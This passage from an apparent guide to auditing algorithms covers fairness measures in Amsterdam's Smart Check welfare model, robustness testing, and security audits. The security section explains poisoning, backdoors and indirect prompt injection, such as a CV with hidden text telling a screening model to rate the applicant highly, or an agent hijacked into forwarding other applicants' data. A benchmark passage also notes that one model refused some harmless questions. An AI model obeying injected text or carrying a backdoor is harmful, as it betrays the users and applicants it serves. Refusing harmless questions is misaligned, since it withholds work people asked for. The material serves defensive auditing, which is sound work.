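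| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The share flagged is another name for the selection rate. The other three measures divide the number of wrong flags by different totals. The false discovery rate divides it by the number of people the model flagged, the false positive share by the number of people in the whole group, and the false positive rate by the number of people who did not merit investigation.

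Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures. For example, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. A critic could therefore call the model biased against non-Dutch applicants, but a defender could correctly reply that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

Lighthouse Reports gives percentages here and keeps the group counts in a separate data file. An auditor should check the counts before relying on the reversal. If the model had flagged 200 people in each group, the 6-point gap in the false discovery rate would have a 95% interval from about −3 to 16 points, so it could be due to chance. The 18-point gap in the false positive rate is less likely to be due to chance, because its interval would run from about 9 to 27 points if each group had 200 people who did not merit investigation.

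### Why they disagree

The share of applications labelled worth investigating, or base rate, differed between the groups. The table doesn't give the base rates, but an auditor can calculate them. Wrong flags made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applications and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applications that did not merit investigation. Dividing the first number by the second shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applications did not merit investigation, so the base rate was about 60%. The same calculation for the Dutch gives about 47%.

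With the base rates, one can fill in the whole confusion matrix for every 1,000 applicants:

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 354 | 177 | 243 | 226 |
| Dutch | 209 | 137 | 261 | 393 |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that connects these quantities:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

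FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and p is the base rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision, and 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, p × N merit investigation, and the model flags TPR × p × N of them. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who did not merit investigation gives the false positive rate. For the two groups in Amsterdam:

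- Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.592 = 0.44
- Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.444 = 0.26

The first factor depends on the base rate. If an engineer rebuilt the model so that both groups had the non-Dutch precision of 67% and true positive rate of 59%, the false positive rate would still be 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants don't merit investigation, so the same proportion of wrong flags falls on a smaller group.

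### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova's result follows from the identity. If two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same precision for both at a given cut-off, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups unless it makes no false positives.

Her example was COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

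Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% are in fact positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are in fact negative have the same average score in both groups.
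- Balance for the positive class: people who are in fact positive have the same average score in both groups.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three only if the data nearly fit one of those two cases. Both results apply to any method of scoring, including a caseworker assigning scores by hand.

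Lighthouse Reports draws a stronger conclusion from the mathematics. It argues that when base rates differ, reducing bias on the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias on the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both. This is a mistake. The theorems rule out a tool with no gap on any of the measures, but a tool with large gaps can often improve on all of them together. Suppose a more accurate model correctly flagged 350 and wrongly flagged 120 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and correctly flagged 270 and wrongly flagged 100 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. With the base rates unchanged, every gap would shrink:

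| Measure | Gap in the first model | Better model, non-Dutch | Better model, Dutch | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 47.0% | 37.0% | 10.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 25.5% | 27.0% | 1.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 12.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 29.8% | 18.9% | 10.9 points |

In an audit, a vendor who cites an impossibility theorem to justify a large gap still has to show that no better model was available. Better features or cleaner labels might have narrowed the gap without widening another.

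### The measure Amsterdam chose

The city's *Fairness handbook* (Muhammad, 2022) starts with the groups a system might harm and the ways it might harm them, then uses a decision tree to pick a measure. For Smart Check, the city worried most about investigating people who had done nothing wrong. It chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would face the same number of wrongful investigations relative to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered a measure of the model's efficiency that captured too little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

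The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the people the model flagged. For the false positive rate, the city also has to know how many unflagged applications were in order, and welfare offices rarely investigate those. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that an organisation can't reliably estimate false positive and false negative rates from past checks without a random sample or further assumptions. The base rates recovered above have the same weakness, because they depend on caseworkers' judgements of applications that nobody fully investigated.

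But the city seems to have overlooked a drawback of this choice. The false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who did merit investigation. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, which would be perfectly fair by the city's definition. Only about 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation, so those 403 would have a 34% risk of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. An honest non-Dutch applicant could reasonably object to this difference.

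Weerts's account of Dutch discrimination law points to another legally relevant measure, the share of each group that is flagged, including correct flags. Selection for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, because it makes a penalty more likely. A gap between groups may still be lawful if the organisation can justify it objectively, by showing that the model serves a legitimate aim, works, and does no more harm than necessary. No fairness measure can settle whether the gap is justified. Weerts also notes that the four-fifths rule has no standing in the Netherlands.

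A different use would call for a different measure. Weerts gives the example of a model used to find people who are entitled to a benefit but don't receive it. A wrong flag does very little harm, while a miss leaves someone without money, so the false negative rate matters most. She interviewed 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public organisations, and some used a decision tree like Amsterdam's. She advises caution with these trees because an organisation has to be able to explain why a measure suits its own model. Several of the professionals said it should not be left to them to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

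### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

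The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which changed how much each past case counted during training. Among cases worth investigating, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the opposite.

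For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of cases in the first and 47% in the second are worth investigating, for an average of 53.5%. The engineer multiplies each positive case in the first group by 0.535/0.60, or about 0.89, and each positive case in the second by 0.535/0.47, or about 1.14. The negative cases get weights of about 1.16 and 0.88, respectively. Both groups then have a base rate of 53.5% in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat features common in the first group as signs that a case is worth investigating.

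The technique worked on the measure the city cared about. In the new test, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. According to its Algorithm Register entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included that statement in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use.

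Other gaps remained or grew. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap in the false discovery rate widened substantially, probably because the new model flagged Dutch applicants on weaker evidence than before. The false positive rate had already been higher for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city later said that it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. The wider gap for parents was a side effect of this correction, and the city could have found it by testing more groups. The impossibility results don't explain it, because they concern several measures for one pair of groups.

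Weerts's more basic objection is that this kind of correction treats every cause of a gap in error rates the same way. The gap can arise because the model predicts less well for one group, because the labels are biased, or because of a real inequality between the groups. If past investigators were too ready to find fault with migrants, for instance, the data don't show which labels are wrong, and reweighting may spare the wrong people. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts said of a constraint such as equal selection that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting it.

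### The 2023 pilot

The city then tried the reweighted model on real applicants. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was about as good as the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The nationality gap had reversed, and Dutch applicants now had a substantially higher false positive share than non-Dutch applicants.

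The comparison with caseworkers is less reliable than it appears because the sources conflict. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, and the city could no longer compare the two directly.

### Why the gap reversed

The cut-off explains part of the failure. The city trained the model on data in which more than half the cases were positive, and the share among ordinary applicants was probably far lower. If only 7% of Dutch applications merited investigation and the first model's error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 27% of Dutch applicants, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. The pilot did not go that badly, but it also flagged too many applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have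 fixed this.

A higher cut-off might not have fixed the bias. Two groups can have differently shaped score distributions, so moving the cut-off can shrink a gap or reverse it. The city could have checked this by calculating the false positive share at several cut-offs.

Biased labels could explain the reversal only if the enforcement staff who judged the flags, or their standards, had changed between the 2022 test and the pilot. In the pilot, the model's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had. The staff may have been quicker to find a problem with men and non-Dutch applicants, which would make flags on women and Dutch applicants look wrong more often. But that habit should have had the same effect in the 2022 test, where men and non-Dutch applicants had more wrong flags.

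The applicants may also have changed, causing a distribution shift. The test data came from 2021 and early 2022, and the pilot took place in 2023. Alternatively, the reweighting may have fitted the test data too closely and overcorrected when applied to new applicants. Overcorrection is a fairly natural explanation for the nationality gap but a poor one for the reversal between men and women, because the city had not corrected for sex.

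Scoring the pilot applications with the original model would help separate these explanations. If that model also wrongly flagged too many Dutch applicants, the reweighting was not the cause. To do this properly, the city would have needed extra investigations, because nobody had checked many of the people whom only the original model would have flagged.

Finally, some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A ratio of 1.22 between women and men would then have a 95% interval of about 0.98 to 1.52, which just includes 1, or no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the interval would be about 1.06 to 1.40. Lighthouse Reports also obtained results for eight demographic divisions. With four measures for each, one or two of the 32 comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

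The cut-off is the best explanation for the extra investigations, but the reversed gaps could come from the reweighting, new applicants, different judgements or chance. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Some figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same.

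### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

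Some critics had opposed the experiment long before the results came in. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued in a letter that running everyone through a model was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that objection would stand even if all four measures had been equal.

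Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that correcting for nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women. Testing every combination of groups would also mean working with small samples. He thought the city had used every tool of responsible AI on a fundamentally bad idea, and suggested it look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

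Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy about the decision for a different reason. By stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They have a good point, because an audit that compares a model only with perfect equality doesn't show whether the existing process would be better. But the pilot gave no good evidence that Smart Check was fairer or more effective than the caseworkers, so this is not a strong argument for keeping it.

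The city has since planned to examine the human process. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those that staff start because something looks suspicious. Random checks would supply outcomes for people nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. But the city would need many of them. If the Participation Council's 3% is right, 1,000 random checks of applications would uncover about 30 cases of fraud, too few to compare most groups.

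## Running a robustness audit

Smart Check's errors may have fallen on different groups in the pilot because of a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it receives in use. A robustness audit checks before release whether a system still satisfies its claim under such changes. It covers unintended changes, such as image noise, blur, a missing form field, a new hospital or region, a later year, or a reworded question. A security audit covers deliberate attacks.

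The auditor lists the plausible changes, decides how severe each should be, sets the pass mark, runs the tests, and reports the results by condition and by group. The list of conditions and the pass mark must both be final before testing, because an auditor who has seen the results can easily drop a condition the system handled badly or lower the pass mark.

### Choosing the conditions

Researchers often choose test conditions by their distance from the original input, such as the number of characters changed in a text or the total change in an image's pixels. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, object that examples within a distance limit may not resemble anything that happens in practice. Distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing two characters turns a dose of 15 mg into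 50 mg, which may change the correct answer, while reordering the paragraphs of a clinical note changes hundreds of characters and should usually make no difference.

Xian and colleagues recommend starting with the problems people expect in a particular task. For software that drafts reports on MRI scans, their examples include scanners from the four biggest vendors, cropped images, common imaging artefacts, typos in the instructions, and images that are not MRI scans. The software may refuse in some of these cases, so the auditor has to decide beforehand when a refusal counts as a success.

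Few developers test this way. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, large models that people adapt to many medical tasks, and found no robustness tests for about 31% of them. For a third of the models, developers had shown similar performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence of robustness when nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only about 10% had results on data from external sites.

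Tests of medical language models often use situations that rarely occur. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies and judged that 11 used situations a clinician could plausibly encounter. Most of the others relied on deceptive prompts, which can be good security tests but are poor evidence of how a model performs when a tired doctor leaves out half the patient's history.

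Some researchers have compiled lists of changes to test for a whole field. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 kinds of image change, 28 of them specific to medicine, across eight types of medical imaging. On questions about the altered images, performance dropped by less than 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from 2025.

An auditor can adapt such a list using fault reports, interviews with staff, and a comparison of the training data with recent records from where the system will be used. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend consulting domain experts before setting the scope or the pass mark, and stating in the report which conditions it excludes. For the warehouse hiring tool, the list might include scanned CVs, missing employment dates, translated CVs, and applicants from a region with different job titles.

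### Setting severity and running the tests

Auditors should base the severity of each test on records of use, where they exist. If a hospital's X-ray images vary in noise, the auditor can test at the typical level and at the level that only one image in 20 exceeds. Testing several levels is better than testing one, because accuracy may hold steady up to a point and then collapse. If the noise is so heavy that a radiologist couldn't read the image either, the auditor learns very little about the model from a wrong answer.

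Besides a measure, a limit and a rule for uncertain results, the criterion should settle which conditions can fail the system by themselves.

The auditor can test the effect of an artificial change, such as added noise, by running the same cases with and without it. Suppose that, in 100 X-rays, noise turns eight right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy drops by six points, but ten patients get a different result, so the report should give both numbers. At a new hospital, the patients, machines and staff all differ, so the auditor can't tell from a fall in accuracy alone what caused it.

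The report should give the number of cases next to each percentage, for every condition and group. Auditors shouldn't assume that the developer has already compared performance across groups. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build medical prediction models, the agents checked performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments.

### The main measures

Most robustness reports use one or more of these numbers:

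- Accuracy drop: accuracy on unchanged inputs minus accuracy under one change.
- Average across corruptions: mean accuracy over a set of artificial changes, such as noise and blur.
- Worst condition: the lowest accuracy under any of the conditions.
- Worst group: the lowest accuracy for any group of people.
- Consistency: the share of cases in which the system is right every time, across repeated tries or harmless variations.

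Some researchers define consistency as giving the same answer every time, which gives full marks to a system that always makes the same mistake.

An accuracy drop means little without the starting accuracy. A model that falls from 65% to 63% drops less than one that falls from 95% to 88%, but it is far less accurate. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild version of this pattern in general-purpose models for tabular data. The models pretrained on real-world data had the largest average drop when the data shifted, but also the best average performance after the shift.

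The accuracy gap between groups can be much larger than the drop caused by a shift in the data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on data from three US states. Its accuracy was 79.6% on average and 66.8% for the worst group, a gap of 12.8 points. When the researchers used data from one state to make predictions in another, average accuracy was 1.4 points lower, at 78.2%, and worst-group accuracy was 64.2%.

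### Mean or worst condition

Imagine that a hospital tests a chest X-ray tool on 100 images under each of five conditions, with a limit of 80% accuracy:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images from fixed machines | 90% |
| Added noise | 88% |
| Images from a later year | 91% |
| Patient's age missing | 89% |
| Images from portable bedside machines | 62% |

The tool passes if the criterion is the mean result, which is 84%, but fails if every condition has to reach the limit, because the worst result is 62%. Chance is a poor explanation for the low figure, since the 95% interval for 62 out of 100 is about 52% to 71%.

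The plain mean depends on which conditions the auditor lists. Adding five mild conditions with 90% accuracy each would raise it to 87% without any change in the tool. The plain mean also gives every condition the same weight, as if a fifth of the hospital's images came from portable machines. It is better to weight each condition by its expected share of images. Accuracy averages 89.5% across the other four conditions, so if 5% of images came from portable machines, overall accuracy would be about 88%. If 40% did, it would be 78.5%, and the tool would fail on its average too.

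A weighted mean is a reasonable criterion when errors are minor and easy to correct. For example, if software sorts a welfare office's letters by topic, a clerk can redirect the ones it gets wrong. The criterion should be performance under the worst condition when failures do serious harm or repeatedly affect the same people. For example, hospitals mostly use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, and good results on other patients' images do not help them. Most hiring, credit, medical and policing systems should also be judged by their worst condition, because the person affected usually gets one decision under one condition.

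Testing more conditions makes a chance failure more likely, just as testing many small groups does in a bias audit. Suppose a tool's true accuracy is 85% under each of 20 conditions, and the auditor tests 100 cases in each. At least one result will fall below 80% about three-quarters of the time. A sensible auditor therefore names a few decisive conditions in advance, tests them on larger samples, and retests any surprising failure on new cases.

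If the image files reliably record the type of machine, the hospital could also send portable images straight to a radiologist and use the tool only for images from fixed machines. The claim and the audit would then cover only fixed machines, and someone would have to check that the routing works.

### New hospitals and regions

At a new site, a model can still rank patients well but miss nearly every case of a condition at its old cut-off. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Across eight findings, one model's AUROC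 fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. But at the cut-off chosen on NIH data, it caught 42% of cases of oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) at NIH and only 0.8%, or one image in 121, at Stanford.

This model could pass an audit on AUROC but fail on the number of cases it detects. The second result matters more to a hospital that plans to use the old cut-off. The hospital could instead choose a new cut-off using some of its own labelled images, then test it on others.

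In Hanoi, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare. They think cleaner labels may explain the rise, because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while the NIH labels came from text mining written reports. A higher score at a new site may therefore reflect better labels.

It is also hard to predict which kind of error will grow. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that X-ray models typically still caught most positive cases at new sites but raised more false alarms, the opposite of the oedema result. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the model, so a good result at one new hospital is weak evidence about the next.

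These failures occur partly because models learn features specific to a hospital, such as those produced by its scanner or staining method. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation by de Jong and colleagues of ten models for tissue images. All ten encoded information about the medical centre, and for nine of them the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that no such model is uniformly robust, and that a pooled average hides where hospital-specific features outweigh biological ones.

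Models that use tables of patient records can fail just as badly. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a model that predicted blood pressure from one set of hospital records. On 1,060 patients from another database, its R² was −0.024, meaning it did slightly worse than guessing the average blood pressure for everyone. Missing fields could explain the failure, so the researchers tried again with only the fields that both databases contained. R² still fell, from 0.214 to −0.115. The relationships the model had learned did not hold at the new sites, even for fields with identical definitions.

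Performance drops much less in some new settings than in others. In *Auto-MD-bench*, models that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, kept only 41% to 63% of their original score at a new hospital. Scores barely changed on two other tasks, one tested at new hospitals and the other in a later period.

Loza and colleagues measured falls in AUROC of between 0.003 and 0.060. The largest came when they predicted high lead levels in children's blood and the training and test data differed in household poverty. The smallest came when they predicted voter turnout in the southern United States from data on other regions. The type of shift mattered more than the model. Their comparison for home-equity loans is less certain because the unshifted test set had only 278 borrowers. With a sample that small, the AUROC is uncertain by at least 0.06 in either direction, which is as large as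 the biggest fall in the study.

Before rejecting a model because it performed poorly at one site, an auditor should check whether that site's patients resemble the people the model is meant for. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares a model's ordinary results at an external hospital with its results for only the patients there who resemble the original ones. The ordinary results suggested that the model generalised poorly, but matching the patients could change that conclusion. The matched result is useful for hospitals with patients like the original ones, but a hospital with a different mix should use its own unmatched result, which reflects the patients it will treat.

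### Repeated tries and reworded questions

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testing each question once may overstate how dependable the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, which differ in names, clause order or picture layout. The correct answer can differ between variants, so a model has to be right each time and can't succeed by repeating the same answer.

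The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 tries in a family, four tries at each of four variants, they averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, would all be right. If c of the six runs are right, that chance is:

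> C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. A question with five of its six runs correct scores 5/15, or one-third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores. A family with three perfect questions and one question with a single wrong run scores 33%, although 23 of its 24 runs were correct.

Such a strict measure widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score, partly because it sometimes refused to answer, which counted as a failure.

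If the top models' errors had been scattered at random, about 60% of families would have had 16 right answers in a row. The actual figure was 86% because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could help with the second kind of question but not the first. Switching to another vendor may not help, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family.

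Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the set is harder than a random sample and the 86% doesn't estimate reliability on everyday questions. The 86% also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right without calculators, but they were not asked to answer all four variants four times.

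The method is easy to copy for a particular system. An auditor could take 100 real questions from benefit claimants, have staff write three natural rewordings of each, and run every version four times. The robustness claim has to include the model's settings, because reasoning effort can change the result substantially. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 63% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort.

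### What a guarantee covers

Some methods offer a guarantee for a whole region of inputs, either with a stated probability or with certainty.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes the statistical approach. The auditor takes one input, applies random changes within a set distance, and estimates how often the output changes. If none of 3,000 random changes alters the output, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such changes would. Zhao considers this more practical than searching for the worst case when nobody is attacking the system, because the rate of failure then matters more than whether a single failing input exists. But the 0.1% limit holds only for the kind of random change the auditor chose, so a good result for random pixel noise is not evidence that the system will handle images from a new scanner.

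Statistical bounds can apply to real shifts too. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses one, Hoeffding's inequality, to classify 14 shifts as harmful or benign by their drop in accuracy. The bound works for data with any distribution but needs many independent cases. At 95% confidence, the measured accuracy could be almost 14 points away from the true value with 100 labelled cases, and about 4 points away with 1,000. The bound covers only the population that supplied the cases, so an auditor needs labelled data from a new site before applying it there.

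A formal guarantee, or certificate, rules out any change of output within a set distance of one input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to get one. Verification software tries to prove that no input in the region changes the output, which can take far too long for large networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that a single failing input, however unlikely, is enough to invalidate the whole region. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The third way is to build a network whose scores can't change faster than a known rate, L, when the input changes. For ordinary straight-line distance, the certified distance is:

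> (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

If L is 1 and the top two scores differ by 0.5, the certified distance is about 0.35. Take a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 255 steps. Brightening every pixel by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of 224/255, or 0.88. The certificate doesn't cover this change, although the prediction might well survive it. Changing one pixel by a third of its full range moves the image only 0.33, so the certificate covers it, but a working scanner would hardly ever make such a change.

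A portable X-ray machine can change the contrast, the angle and the patient's posture at once, so its images are likely to lie far outside the region. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that after a strong shift in the data, good certified results don't generally guarantee robustness even to the same small changes. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model misses a tumour, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss the tumour in every slightly different version of the image.

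Certificates are more useful when the size of a change has a known limit. If a blood pressure monitor is accurate to within 3 units, an auditor can ask for proof that no error up to that size would change a patient's risk category. The certified region then matches the errors the monitor can make.

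## Running a security audit

A security audit tests a system against people who want it to fail. A robustness audit tests it against changes with ordinary causes, such as a new scanner, so an auditor can estimate how often each change occurs. If a screening tool misjudges one unusual CV layout in 10,000, the error hardly matters while layouts vary by accident, but it becomes a serious problem once an applicant discovers that layout and sells it as a template.

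Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They classify attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract confidential information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on its use. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on AI agents, which can take actions by using software tools. Comments are open until 18 December.

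### The main classes of attack

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures of other people. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

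Real attacks can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring images. An auditor who tests only mathematically optimised attacks could miss these.

Poisoning happens during training. An attacker who can add or change training records may make the whole model worse, change its output for a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. For example, a bank that retrains its credit model on recent applications could end up approving anyone who gives a certain combination of answers. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor, because the test cases don't contain the pattern. The auditor therefore has to find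 out where the training data came from and who could have changed them.

Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Documented cases include Gmail's spam filter and the malware classification service VirusTotal, which both kept learning from material outsiders sent them. A model that no longer learns after release is less exposed. But a vendor may build its tool on another company's pre-trained model, and backdoors in such models can survive further training.

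In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a system and uses the answers to build a copy. The copy is rarely exact, but it can be close enough to be useful. A fraudster with a copy of a bank's credit model could practise on it until a false application passed, then send the bank only that one, which would look normal. Limiting the number of queries helps, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around such limits.

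Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injections, affect systems that use language models to read documents. An applicant might add an instruction to a CV to rate them highly, in text the recruiter can't see. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents through the same channel, and may follow text in a document as if it were an instruction. The harm is greater if the model can also take actions. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that make an agent do something harmful, such as sending out its user's sensitive data. A hijacked screening tool with access to email could forward other applicants' CVs to a stranger.

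Some attacks target the people in the training data, including membership inference, which belongs in a privacy audit.

### The procedure

The auditor starts by writing down the threat model. For the warehouse employer's tool, it might describe two attackers:

> An applicant knows that the employer uses a language model but can't query it directly. She can submit five CVs and learns only whether she gets an interview. A CV-writing service has the same knowledge but can submit 2,000 CVs for its clients and compare the results.

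Next, the auditor lists the assets, meaning anything an attacker could damage or take. Here they include the ranking of applicants, the applicants' personal data, the training data, the model's weights, and any email account or database that the tool can reach. For each asset, the auditor works out how an attacker could get to it, whether through the CV upload form, the vendor's staff or a supplier.

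The auditor then runs a fixed test suite, which is the same set of known attacks for every version of the system. Vassilev and colleagues list several public resources, including AgentDojo, a benchmark for hidden instructions, and the testing tools Garak and PyRIT. A fixed suite takes few resources to run and is very good for checking whether an old fault has come back. However, a vendor can download a public suite and adjust its system until it passes.

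Human testers can look for attacks that aren't in the suite. They should include someone who knows the work, since an experienced recruiter can tell which oddities in a CV would go unnoticed. They should usually also have more access than the attackers in the threat model, such as access to the model's weights or the wording of its instructions. This partly makes up for their lack of time, since testers may have only two weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the tool is in use.

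After the vendor repairs a fault, the auditor should repeat the attack that worked, run the whole suite again, and give the testers a description of the repair and time to try to defeat it. Otherwise, a filter that blocks only the exact wording of the reported attack would pass. The auditor should also run ordinary CVs through the repaired tool, because a repair can make the tool work less well for honest applicants.

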